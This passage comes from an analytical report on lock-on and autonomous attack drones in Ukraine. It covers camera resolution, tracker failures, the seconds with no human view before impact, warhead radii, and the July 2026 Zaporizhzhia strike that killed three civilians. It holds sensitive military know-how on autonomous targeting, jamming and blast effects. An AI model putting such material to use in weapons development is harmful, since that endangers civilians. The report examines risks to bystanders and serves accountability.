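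Human operators make mistakes too. Ukrainian decoys routinely trick Russian drone operators into wasting ammunition, Breaking Defense reported, although it added that machine vision has proved even easier to fool. CSIS is more optimistic and expects AI to pick up subtle differences that tired people miss, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the main difficulties for current software. Igor Raikov, a Ukrainian platoon commander, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that Russian troops now hide so well that only a person can identify and mark them. Whatever the error rates, a pilot who sees people raise their hands can change his mind about the attack, which a simple tracker cannot do because it makes no judgement about the target in the first place.

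### How much a cheap camera shows

The camera limits what both the pilot and the software can make out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the picture is 720 pixels wide and the lens covers 90 degrees. At 500 metres the picture spans 1,000 metres, so a 7-metre truck seen from the side is about 5 pixels long and a person is less than a pixel wide. With a 30-degree lens, the truck is about 19 pixels long, but a person is still little more than 1 pixel wide and 5 tall. A pilot could lock onto that truck with almost no chance of seeing who is standing next to it.

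The picture improves as the drone approaches. At 50 metres, the narrower lens would show the same person almost 50 pixels tall. The onboard camera therefore has its best view of the people around the target at the end of the flight, when the operator has often lost the video and a simple tracker uses nothing outside the box.

Estimates of useful range differ widely. One Ukrainian developer found FPV cameras inadequate at 500 metres, while CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. CSIS also reports that ZIR can lock on from 1 kilometre and strike with a precision of roughly 90 centimetres. According to RBC-Ukraine, a soldier who took part in trials of the TFL-1 said it could track a moving target from 400 metres. Better cameras and narrower lenses could explain part of the difference, but manufacturers also have an interest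 in quoting their best results. None of these figures measures how often a tracker stays on the right vehicle when a similar one is close by, which matters more to people in the area than the maximum range.

Some drones carry thermal cameras, which show heat instead of reflected light. A person or a running engine stands out at night, but uniforms, paint and the markings on an ambulance mostly disappear, and window glass hides the people inside a car. The pictures can also be coarse. UAS Vision shows TFL-1 drones with thermal cameras called Kurbas-256 and Kurbas-640. If those numbers are image widths in pixels, as is common, the smaller model has about a third as many pixels across as the camera in the example. CSIS found that fog, rain and snow make both ordinary and infrared sensors less effective.

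### How a tracker loses its target

A tracker loses its object when nothing in the picture matches the stored record well enough. This can happen when smoke, dust, a tree or a building hides a truck for a second or two. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* argues that modules costing $100 or less typically rely on basic contrast, and that they fail easily when something blocks the view, the background is cluttered or the target manoeuvres sharply. FLIR sells a more expensive product and so has a commercial reason to criticise cheap modules, but Brave1, which promotes the Ukrainian systems, also admits that poor cameras can prevent the software from locking onto objects correctly.

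The tracker may also switch to the wrong object. If the truck passes behind a similar one, the box can follow the other vehicle, and the score may stay high and give no sign of the error because the two look alike. This may make little difference in a military column, but on a road with civilian traffic the drone could kill people whom nobody chose to attack.

The Lancet-3 filmed in January 2024 veered from an armoured vehicle into a pile of debris. Drift could explain this, since the picture changes fastest just before impact, but so could a false recognition. The footage doesn't show the cause. Other Lancet videos from that winter showed a box around the target and the words "target locked", but Breaking Defense noted that the box might only have highlighted the target for an operator who was still steering.

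In mid-February the journalist David Hambling pointed out that the box and the caption had been missing from new Lancet videos for about two weeks. He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Three specialists whom Breaking Defense consulted found this plausible, though nobody could confirm it without Russian documents or the drone's code. The change came within weeks of the debris footage, which fits his explanation. If Russia did withdraw the feature, it apparently brought it back later, given the image-guided Lancet that reached Kyiv in 2026.

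Later failures had other causes. In a test in western Ukraine, a D4 attack drone had to find a civilian car using pictures just taken by a reconnaissance drone. Light rain blurred the D4's camera soon after launch, and it strayed off course for about 20 minutes before recovering and reaching the car. The operators could have taken over but decided to wait. In the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, the software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and exploded near a petrol station, killing three people, according to The Insider.

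### After the link or the lock fails

If the link fails before lock-on, the VGI-9's cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction so that it can cross a jammed area and the operator can regain control on the far side. Khomenko reports in *Ukraine’s Vyriy Adds “Cruise Control” to FPV Drones to Outsmart Russian Jamming* that the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy has added a similar mode. Neither mode steers the drone towards a target.

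Other drones may explode when they come down. Jamming brought down a Russian FPV drone in the Kherson region before it could lock on, and Ukrainian soldiers recovered it intact. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* explains that the drone had a circuit to set off the charge if it fell, but the circuit didn't work because the operator had forgotten a fuse. If he had remembered it, the charge would have exploded wherever the drone landed.

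A locked-on drone usually continues its attack if the operator loses contact. The Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone with a TFL-1 module that Ukraine cleared for military use in July 2026, completes the attack without the operator, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). The VGI-9 does the same.

Much less is public about what drones do after losing both the operator link and the target lock. FLIR says ordinary systems are committed to the target until impact or loss of track, with little ability to reassess on the way. The company's own design can break off, hold at a distance and attack again, depending on the approach, the tracker's confidence, the state of navigation and "operational constraints". Those constraints could include people near the target, but FLIR doesn't mention them. The vision system on the captured Russian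 drone could also detonate the charge, but Militarnyi doesn't say when it would do so. The makers of the TFL-1, the VGI-9 and the Lancet have not publicly explained what their drones do if the lock fails with no operator in contact.

Each possible response carries a different risk. A drone that keeps its last heading explodes wherever that heading leads. Self-destruction may be safer over an empty field, but not low over a street. A drone that searches again may recover the same truck, and FLIR's tracker is designed to do this by learning features that distinguish one vehicle from others of its type. If the software matches only the category "truck", it may accept any truck it finds. If it accepts a different truck from the one the pilot chose, a strike that began as operator-locked has become machine-selected.

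## How much can change between the last human view and impact?

A drone that locks on to a parked truck from 500 metres and flies at 120 kilometres an hour hits it 15 seconds later. If the link fails at lock-on, the time without a human view, measured from the last usable picture a person sees to the impact, is also 15 seconds. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 21 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 208 metres.

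These calculations are illustrative, not measurements of a real strike, but the starting distance and speed are realistic. Kyiv Post gives the same figures as the limits of TAF's module against a stationary target. At half the speed, the drone would need 30 seconds, and everything around the truck would have twice as long to change. The time is shorter if the link holds for longer. If a jammer on the truck cuts the command link at 200 to 300 metres, a typical reach for small sets, the pilot loses control for only the last six to nine seconds and may still be able to watch.

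### Who can walk into the blast

Whether 21 metres matters depends on the warhead. A typical FPV drone carries 2 kilograms, usually an anti-tank grenade, David Hambling writes in CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal published at West Point. Anti-tank grenades concentrate much of their force in a narrow jet, but crews also fit fragmentation warheads, which throw metal in all directions. One Ukrainian model weighs 1.4 kilograms, holds 1,480 fragments and has a damage radius of 8 metres, according to Spetstechnoexport's *FRAG-05-1480 1.4 kg "Kavun"*. *40mm OG-7V HE-FRAG AR-7V*, a page by the Bulgarian manufacturer Arcus, gives 14 metres for a fragmentation round that fits the RPG-7 launcher. Drones with lock-on also carry fragmentation warheads. *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* describes one that combines the TFL-1 with a 60-millimetre fragmentation mortar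 round.

Single fragments can injure people well beyond these radii, so none of them marks a safe distance. Not everyone within them is hurt, either. Hambling notes that a smaller grenade with a claimed radius of 6 metres frequently fails to incapacitate its target.

With the 8-metre warhead, a person 29 metres from the truck at lock-on can reach the edge of the circle by the time the drone hits. The circle covers about 200 square metres, but a walker could reach it within 15 seconds from anywhere in an area of about 2,640 square metres, 13 times as large. With the 14-metre warhead, the person could start from 35 metres away.

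Most people in that larger area will not be walking towards the truck, and some will be walking away. A driver who gets out at lock-on and keeps walking is 21 metres away at impact, outside both radii. A pilot who has lost the picture can't tell whether people have moved towards the truck or away from it. Cars add more uncertainty because a family that was 200 metres down the road at lock-on could be pulling up beside the truck at impact.

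### When the target drives away

If the target is moving, the place of impact moves too. Suppose the drone locks onto a car driving straight away from it at 50 kilometres an hour. The drone closes the gap at only 70 kilometres an hour, so it needs about 26 seconds instead of 15 and hits the car about 357 metres further along the road.

The point of impact is 857 metres from the drone at lock-on. It may be behind a bend or a row of trees, or in the next village, in which case the pilot has never seen it. On a straight, open road it would be in the picture, but far too small for the pilot to see who was there. A pilot could correctly judge that the car was military and the road around it empty, and the drone could still hit the car beside a bus stop.

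The car's direction makes a large difference. If the car is driving towards the drone, the flight shortens to about 11 seconds and the impact comes 147 metres nearer. If the car starts out driving across the drone's path, a drone with a simple tracker, which always points it at its target, needs about 18 seconds, and the car travels about 250 metres.

Most current modules can't lock onto a moving car from 500 metres. TAF's limit is 150 metres, which would reduce the chase to about 8 seconds and 107 metres. But Kyiv Post also gives a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour for moving targets and doesn't make clear whether this applies to the drone or the target. If it applies to the drone, the drone would gain on the car by only 10 kilometres an hour and need 54 seconds to reach it, while the car covered 750 metres. The newer TFL-1 can reportedly lock on at 1,000 metres to a vehicle doing 80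 kilometres an hour. If that vehicle were driving away, a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would need 90 seconds to catch it and would hit it 2 kilometres down the road.

### When a person becomes recognisable

The pilot also loses the part of the flight when the camera shows the most detail. The level of detail depends on the width of the scene, which is 2R·tan(θ/2), where R is the distance and θ is the lens's angle of view. With a 90-degree lens and a picture 640 pixels wide, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 1 pixel high at 500 metres and 11 pixels high at 50 metres.

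The usual rule of thumb for how much detail an observer needs comes from John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US military. In 1958 he measured how many pairs of light and dark lines a display had to resolve across an object for observers to have an even chance of completing a task. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists his results as 1 pair to detect that something of military interest is there, 4 to recognise its class, such as a jeep or a tank, and 6.4 to identify the specific type within that class. Each pair takes at least two pixels, so the thresholds are roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels across the object.

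Applied to a person's height and the 90-degree camera, these thresholds give the following distances:

- detection at about 270 metres, 8 seconds before impact
- recognition at 68 metres, 2 seconds before impact
- identification at about 42 metres, 1.3 seconds before impact

Johnson's classes were military objects, so what recognition and identification mean for people is open to interpretation. Recognition might mean telling a person from a dog or a fence post, and identification might mean telling a rifle from a shovel. No number of pixels can establish that somebody is a civilian, but with fewer than about 8 the pilot can hardly begin to judge.

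These distances are probably too long. A person is much narrower than tall, and a later US model, ACQUIRE, accounts for both dimensions. For someone half a metre wide, its thresholds give a recognition distance of 49 metres, or 1.5 seconds of flight. Johnson also ignored clutter. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which observers needed 0.5 line pairs to detect a target in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. At 2.5 pairs, the pilot would detect the person at 109 metres instead of 270. However, a moving target is traditionally assumed to need only two-thirds as much detail as a still one.

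Observers also need time to search. A 1978 extension of Johnson's work gives a typical search time of 6.8 seconds when the picture has just enough detail for an even chance of finding the target, and less time when there is more detail. A pilot diving at a truck already knows where it is, but has to search for a bystander, who could come from any side.

Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004) go further in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, calling the Johnson criteria fundamentally flawed because they count only the finest detail a camera can resolve and ignore how well it shows everything coarser. The criteria are therefore too crude to determine whether a pilot recognises someone at 68 metres or 55. But they are good enough to show that recognition with this camera comes in the last few seconds, since even doubling the recognition distance would add only 2 seconds.

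### Better cameras and longer lenses

Real FPV cameras often have wider lenses than the one in the example. In *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021) studied experienced pilots using a simulator with a 120-degree view. At that angle, with 640 pixels, recognition would come at 39 metres, just over a second before impact. A wide view helps the pilot to fly, but it spreads the same pixels over more ground.

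Several Ukrainian cameras do better on paper. The Kurbas-256 thermal camera has 256 by 192 pixels and a 50-degree view, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine launches production of thermal imaging cameras for FPV drones*. Militarnyi's *Odd Systems Develops Ukrainian Svitlych-662 Daytime Camera for Drones* describes a later daytime camera from the same manufacturer, with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a choice of lenses. Odd Systems' newest thermal camera, the Kurbas-640 Beta, takes lenses from 8 to 103 degrees, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian Odd Systems presented a new generation thermal imaging camera for drones*. The table assumes that the Beta keeps its predecessor's 640-pixel width, and it uses invented lens angles for the daytime camera.

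| Camera and lens | Person's height at 500 m | Person's height at 50 m | Recognition distance (8 pixels) | Width of scene at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example camera, 640 pixels, 90° | 1 pixel | 11 pixels | 68 m | 100 m |
| Kurbas-256, 50° | 1 pixel | 9 pixels | 58 m | 47 m |
| Svitlych-662, 1,920 pixels, 90° | 3 pixels | 33 pixels | 204 m | 100 m |
| Svitlych-662, 1,920 pixels, 30° | 12 pixels | 122 pixels | 761 m | 27 m |
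| Kurbas-640 Beta, 8° | 16 pixels | 156 pixels | 972 m | 7 m |

The long distances seem plausible. N-Vision Optics says its thermal sight, which has 640 pixels and a 9-degree view, lets a user recognise a man at 820 metres with 60 per cent probability. For the same sight, the method used for the table gives 864 metres. But makers often calculate such figures instead of measuring them, so this comparison tests the arithmetic more than the criteria.

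A pilot with a narrow lens could therefore recognise a person before lock-on, but would see less of the area around the target, as the last column shows. At 50 metres, the 8-degree lens shows a strip 7 metres wide, little more than the truck, so a person 5 metres to one side of the truck's centre is out of the picture. Navigating with such a lens would also be very hard. Digital zoom, which the Beta offers too, only enlarges the pixels the camera already has.

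A better camera also helps the pilot only as far as the radio link carries the detail. Analogue video adds horizontal bands and flickering brightness. *AnalogDepth* (Amorim and Proença, 2026) recorded both in indoor tests, where the noise made a leading AI model misjudge the shape of walls and floors. The tests did not involve pilots, but the same bands appear on a pilot's screen. The Svitlych-662 connects directly to an onboard computer, so the software avoids this noise and may work from a full high-definition picture while the pilot sees a poorer one.

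### The latest useful look

Even with perfect video, a pilot could do little in the last second or two before impact, so losing the link then puts bystanders at no extra risk. How much of the 15 seconds is too late for the pilot to change the outcome depends on how long it takes for the video to reach the pilot, the pilot to react, the motors to respond, and the drone to turn far enough to miss.

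The best digital FPV systems delay video by 25 to 35 milliseconds, according to Model Aviation's *Digital FPV is here*, and the fastest analogue ones by less. Sending video over a network typically took 150 to 180 milliseconds in the robot tests that *Where does latency in WebRTC video streaming come from?* describes. The delays of two to three seconds that CSIS heard about from Ukraine are far longer.

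Drone pilots need at least a few tenths of a second to react. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza tracked the eyes of 21 experienced drone pilots and found an average of 220 milliseconds between an eye movement and the matching command. Those pilots were flying a course they knew. An experiment cited in *Shoot or Don’t Shoot?*, a paper on police training, is closer to a drone strike. Officers who already had their guns aimed at a suspect took 380 milliseconds to fire after the suspect first moved. They were waiting for that movement, whereas a drone pilot has to notice something unexpected, understand it and change a decision already made, so one second is a reasonable guess for the pilot's reaction time.

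The motors of a typical small drone can take 50 milliseconds or more to reach full speed (Oscar Liang, *FPV Drone Latency Explained*). Moving sideways by a distance y with acceleration a then takes √(2y/a), a formula Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) use for drones that dodge thrown balls in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*. Multiplying the closing speed by the sum of all the delays gives the latest distance at which the drone can still swerve, before adding a margin for the size of the drone and the obstacle.

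A drone with a heavy warhead turns slowly, so these estimates use a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about that of gravity. In the best case, the video is fast, the pilot reacts as quickly as the police officers, and the drone needs to move only 3 metres to miss the truck. The delays are then 0.03, 0.38, 0.05 and 0.77 seconds, a total of 1.2 seconds, during which the drone covers 41 metres. In a more ordinary case, the video takes 0.17 seconds, the pilot needs a full second, and the drone has to move 14 metres in case it crashes and explodes. The total is then 2.9 seconds, or 96 metres. With CSIS's delay of two to three seconds, the total rises to about 5 or 6 seconds, and the pilot has to act before the drone is within roughly 160 to 190 metres of the truck.

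So the objection holds for the last one to three seconds with a good link, and for about twice as long with a slow one. In the ordinary case, a pilot could still have stopped the attack during the first 12 of the 15 seconds. A person walking covers 17 of the 21 metres in that time.

How much the pilot can do with those seconds depends on the camera. With the cheaper, 640-pixel camera, a person at 96 metres is under 6 pixels high, which is enough to detect but too few to recognise. The pilot could call off the attack because something was moving near the truck, but usually without knowing what it was. This camera allows recognition in time only in the best case, and then for less than a second. With the 1,920-pixel camera and the same lens, the pilot could recognise a person at 204 metres, which leaves about 3 seconds to act.

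The pilot also has to be looking in the right place. The pilots in Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza's study first looked at the next gate about 1.5 seconds before they reached it and kept their eyes on the path ahead. A pilot steering a dive by hand probably does the same and may miss someone entering from the edge of the picture. Lock-on could help, because a pilot who no longer has to steer can watch the surroundings if the link holds. An abort command that disarmed the warhead would also help, because the drone would not have to turn away. The latest useful moment in the ordinary case would then move from 2.9 seconds before impact to 1.2 seconds.

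### What a longer lock-on range allows

Longer lock-on ranges let crews attack from outside more of the jamming, but they also lengthen the time when there may be nobody watching. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* reports that a Ukrainian interceptor already locks on to aircraft from 2 kilometres away, although its pilot can still control thrust and detonate the drone. The table assumes that the drone flies at 120 kilometres an hour and loses its link at lock-on, and that a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour.

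| Lock-on range | Time without a human view, parked target | Distance a walker covers | Distance a passing car covers | Time without a human view, target driving away | How far the impact point moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 4.5 s | 6 m | 63 m | 8 s | 107 m |
| 300 m | 9 s | 13 m | 125 m | 15 s | 214 m |
| 500 m | 15 s | 21 m | 208 m | 26 s | 357 m |
| 1,000 m | 30 s | 42 m | 417 m | 51 s | 714 m |
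| 2,000 m | 60 s | 84 m | 833 m | 103 s | 1,429 m |

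## What does the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike of July 2026 show?

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone had no link to an operator and carried software that could choose a target. If they are right, nobody watched through its camera at any point in the flight.

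Their findings became widely known on 24 August, when The New York Times published an investigation that drew on Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic specialists. Most later accounts summarise that article, so they add little evidence.

### How the attack unfolded

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), operators sent this one towards the petrol station, and near the end of the flight its software was to pick the exact point to hit. The target was most likely a propane tank, a type of object the developers had trained the software to recognise. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering there.

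On the day of the strike, the regional governor said that the drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars, according to the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні (2026). Both versions could be true if the building stands at the edge of the forecourt. By that evening, the emergency service had counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a teenage student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, who died later of his wounds.

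Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, said that 54 strikes on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July killed four people and injured 29 (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, *Russia's new target*, CNN, 2026). A strike on 9 July killed one person (DSnews.ua, 2026), so the drone that missed its target on 6 July seems to have killed the other three. The mayor's count doesn't separate AI-guided drones from piloted ones, so it can't show which kind was more dangerous to people nearby.

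### The evidence that nobody was steering

The table sets out the evidence that Meduza, The Insider and DroneXL list in their accounts of the investigation.

| Evidence | Who examined or reported it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator's signals | Ukrainian investigators, from wreckage | Nobody steered the drone by radio | Whether it flew to fixed coordinates or chose a target |
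| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | The Ukrainian side | Nobody was receiving video by radio | Whether the drones could still receive commands |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras | Ukrainian investigators; Nvidia identified the model from photographs | The drone could run image-recognition software | What the software was doing |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian officials and experts | The drone could navigate by comparing the ground with pictures | How it chose its target |
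| Code listing types of object to attack | Ukrainian officials and experts | The software could recognise those objects | What it recognised on 6 July |

The missing antenna and the radio silence support each other. A drone that transmits nothing might still receive commands, but not by radio without an antenna. A fibre-optic drone would also send no radio signals, but its cable and spool would probably have turned up in the wreckage.

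The Jetson computer and the terrain images could belong to a drone that was only navigating to a fixed point. DroneXL reports that the V2U, an earlier Russian drone, used the same computer to match camera frames with stored terrain, which let it fly through satellite-navigation jamming. This weakens DroneXL's argument that a drone flying to preprogrammed coordinates would have no use for a Jetson.

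The evidence that the drone selected its own target consists of its code and the missing antenna. In a piloted drone, the same code might only have suggested targets for a person to accept. With no link to the drone, nobody could have accepted a target, so a program that recognised a propane tank and attacked it would have made the selection without human approval. The experts could read the code because the computer was not encrypted, but outsiders know what the code contains only from what Ukrainian officials told the Times.

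The accounts also differ about which drone the computer came from. Meduza writes that the readable computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, and DroneXL reports Jetsons in the wreckage of both the 6 July drone and other Molniyas. The Insider mentions only the wreckage of other drones. Officials showed the Times two AI-equipped drones, and its reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the article has no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Nvidia's confirmation is useful because the company is not a party to the war, but Nvidia confirmed only the model of computer. It also said it does not sell the part in Russia and can't trace units that resellers pass on.

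Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicising Russian weapons that kill civilians without human control, but Ukrainian specialists had described such drones before there were any deaths to explain. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who now advises the defence minister, said on 3 July that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas en masse in Zaporizhzhia. The report also includes his earlier description of a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. He then expected its navigation and targeting to become fully autonomous soon, which suggests he was not yet sure how much this version could do.

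Even if every item in the table is correct, it is unclear what happened in the final seconds. The drone may have recognised a tank and flown straight at it with the apartment building in the way, or it may have strayed off course before the software found a target. A recording of the camera's view and the software's markings would settle the question, but the published evidence consists of parts, stored images and code.

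Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Earlier cases could have gone undocumented. According to Calibre Defence, Ukrainian military intelligence had already described the V2U as able to search for and select targets itself. Russia was reportedly launching dozens of drones a day in 2025, probably of the same type. Investigators would have had much less evidence from any strike where the explosion destroyed the drone's computer or the computer was encrypted.

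### How the Molniya lost its operator

Beskrestnov distinguishes between recognising a target, selecting it with AI and steering to it automatically, which people often confuse after seeing a video of an attack (prm.ua). Some Molniyas could already recognise targets and steer to them automatically. Kohanets describes footage of their automatic lock-on in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*. Ukrainians could intercept this footage because the drone was still sending its picture by radio.

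Operators of the Molniya-2, a piloted version, were already losing their final look. In February 2026 the Russian news site www1.ru (2026) relayed a television report that the video disappears when the drone dives, at up to 200 kilometres an hour. The report treated this as no problem because by then it was clear that the drone had reached its target, and said that nine out of ten drones with new firmware reached theirs. In May a Russian operator with the call sign Artist said that the drone could now finish an attack by itself from up to 500 metres away after losing its link. It would cover that distance in nine seconds at 200 kilometres an hour. www1.ru's *“Molniya-2” drones, invulnerable to electronic warfare, have received a new combat function* (2026) quotes him as saying that beginners need this feature because the dive is difficult.

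Also in May, Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas, after several months of testing self-targeting on the V2U, according to the Times investigation. On some of those V2U flights, a person still picked the target and the software handled only the last part of the flight. By late June, Russian crews were typically launching up to ten autonomous Molniyas at various times of day, Ukrainian police and military units said in sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). The article reads like publicity for the interceptors that shot down some of these drones, so its praise of the interceptors is less reliable than its description of the launches.

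The move from operator-locked to machine-selected strikes is a small technical change. The camera, the recognition software and the computer, which costs only a few hundred dollars, can stay the same. Developers have to let the program act on a detection that a pilot would otherwise have accepted or rejected. The drone then no longer needs a radio link to attack.

If jamming cuts a drone's link at lock-on, the operator has at least seen the object and its surroundings seconds before impact. When a drone is built without a link, the last human view is whatever picture the planners used, which may be days old. At 120 kilometres an hour, the speed in the earlier examples, a flight of 14 kilometres takes seven minutes. Many drivers spend less time than that at a petrol station, so everyone on the forecourt could have arrived after the launch.

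Nobody can call off a drone that has no receiver, even where there is no jamming. The attacker accepts this before launch in exchange for a drone that jammers can't cut off from its pilot and radio detectors can't pick up. Beskrestnov warned on 3 July that a drone detector "no longer saves you". Small Wars Journal points out that an attack without a link may also leave no operator's log or video, which makes it harder to establish what happened.

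On 6 July the people who planned the attack reportedly chose the station and left the exact object to the software, which makes the strike machine-selected. But if the station had only one propane tank, the software had almost nothing to choose between. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the weapon to the Times as a preprogrammed tool, trained in simulation to seek out specific objects. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on the definition.

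Russia is also developing operator-locked drones. The Geran Seeker, a variant of the long-range Shahed, carries mesh modems that keep it in contact with a pilot. The pilot can select a train's locomotive when the drone is about a kilometre away, and the drone then guides itself in, Beskrestnov said in a report by NV.

### Could a pilot have prevented the deaths?

Three things went wrong for the people at the petrol station: planners chose to attack it, the software was set to look for a propane tank there, and the drone hit a building on the way. A pilot with a working video feed would have been more likely to prevent some of these than others.

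People chose the station, and the choice fitted a campaign against petrol stations. The Center for Information Resilience, a non-profit that investigates war crimes, recorded 66 Russian attacks on Ukrainian petrol stations in June, up from 15 in May, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). The Russian drone unit Rubicon published a video of nine such attacks. Before the tests of AI-guided Molniyas began, a drone hit a gas module at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Khomenko, in *Russian FPV Drone Allegedly Reaches Zaporizhzhia for the First Time*, reports that it may have been an FPV drone, in which case a pilot was probably watching. A pilot with orders to hit the station on 6 July would have recognised it and very likely continued the attack.

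Kharchenko says the stations have no military significance. The defence expert Viktor Kevliuk partly disagrees. He thinks Russia is mainly aiming at civilians, but says Ukrainian troops still rely heavily on commercial stations near the front. Ukraine attacks petrol stations too. Gwara Media reports a count of 51 such attacks in the Russian regions of Belgorod and Kursk in July. The former security service officer Ivan Stupak told the Kyiv Independent that Russian troops refuel at the stations in Belgorod. The people planning an attack have to judge whether a particular station is a lawful target, and a picture from the drone's last few seconds would rarely settle that.

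Nothing suggests that the software picked the wrong object. The tests concentrated on petrol pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment offices, so the developers seem to have wanted it to find a tank. Local air defence officials told the Times that they did not know why Russia had chosen these targets. One possible reason is that propane tanks stay in place and look much alike, which makes them easy to train on. Unlike a program that only looks for tanks, a pilot could have noticed people next to the tank and waited for them to leave, or aimed at an emptier part of the site.

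The Kyiv Independent reports that station owners are now removing their liquefied gas tanks or encasing them in concrete. Concrete may hide a tank from the software as well as protect it from the blast. It isn't publicly known what the drone does if it reaches a station and finds no tank.

A pilot would have had the best chance of avoiding the building. Suppose the drone was flying at 200 kilometres an hour and had to move 20 metres sideways to clear it. With the ordinary delays and sideways acceleration from the earlier example, the pilot would have had to react about 180 metres away. At that distance, a person is 3 pixels tall in the 640-pixel camera with the 90-degree lens, but a building 50 metres wide spans about 89 pixels, so a competent pilot should have seen it in time.

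That assumes the pilot still had video. The piloted Molniya-2 reportedly loses its video in the dive, and tall buildings can block the radio link to an operator more than 14 kilometres away. A human crew could therefore have hit the same wall.

A skilled pilot could have steered round the building, but the drone would then probably have hit the propane tank. The explosion might have killed fewer people or many more, depending on who was on the forecourt and how much gas was in the tank. The pilot could have made sure that nobody died only by giving up the attack, and there is little reason to think this crew would have done so, given how many petrol stations Russian crews were attacking that summer.

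### The reported test near Chasiv Yar

A Ukrainian company may have carried out a similar autonomous attack two years earlier. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that in mid-2024 ten quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, after cutting their communications link. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drones searched for targets and struck without any human input, killing two Russian soldiers.

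The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, who says the drones were his. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. In AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he says nobody could see video from the drones or contact them in what he calls "Terminator Mode". The count of two deaths must therefore come from some other observation, perhaps by a reconnaissance drone overhead. Kokhanovskyy is the original source and has a commercial interest in being known for advanced drones, so his statement is not independent confirmation of the killings, though some coverage presents it as confirmation. Nobody has published wreckage or code to compare with the evidence from Zaporizhzhia.

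The task Kokhanovskyy describes is simpler than telling a soldier from a civilian, so the story may be plausible even though lock-on often failed in 2024. He told New Scientist that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". The software only had to detect people or vehicles and steer the drones into them, because the people who chose the area had already decided that everyone in it was an enemy. By his description, the drones would also have attacked a civilian who had stayed behind, a soldier trying to surrender or a Ukrainian who had strayed into the area.

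The software near Chasiv Yar had a much wider choice of targets than the software in Zaporizhzhia. It could attack anyone it found in a stretch of the front, while the Molniya was searching for one type of object at a known address. But the Molniya flew into a city full of civilians. The number of bystanders at risk depends heavily on where people send a weapon, so it can't be judged well from how much the weapon selects for itself.

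Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people involved works better. Poor results may be the reason, but it may also be that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Officials have indicated that the government is discussing looser rules with defence companies.

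### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

According to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine's armed forces are also testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. There were no reports of deaths from those attacks when the Times published its investigation. Fedorov's statement is more credible than a company owner's because he ran the ministry responsible and because admitting to such tests doesn't help Ukraine while it condemns Russia's. But it is one person's account, and it leaves out what the drones may attack and whether anyone watches them during attacks.

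In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, Fedorov expects the next stage of military development to bring systems that can attack targets independently. The official position is more cautious. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since the start of the year but says a human still decides on each strike. Both can be true if the army keeps the Crimean tests separate from its ordinary operations, or if the ministry counts a decision to send a drone into an area as a decision to strike.

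Descriptions of individual drones are also imprecise. LB.ua (2026), citing March comments by soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, writes that the Bumblebee can work "with a pilot and without". That could mean the drone finds its own target, or only that it finishes the attack after a pilot has locked on. Janes's source close to the manufacturer said the company does not support fully autonomous target selection, which suggests the second meaning.

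## Did live video protect civilians while operators still had it?

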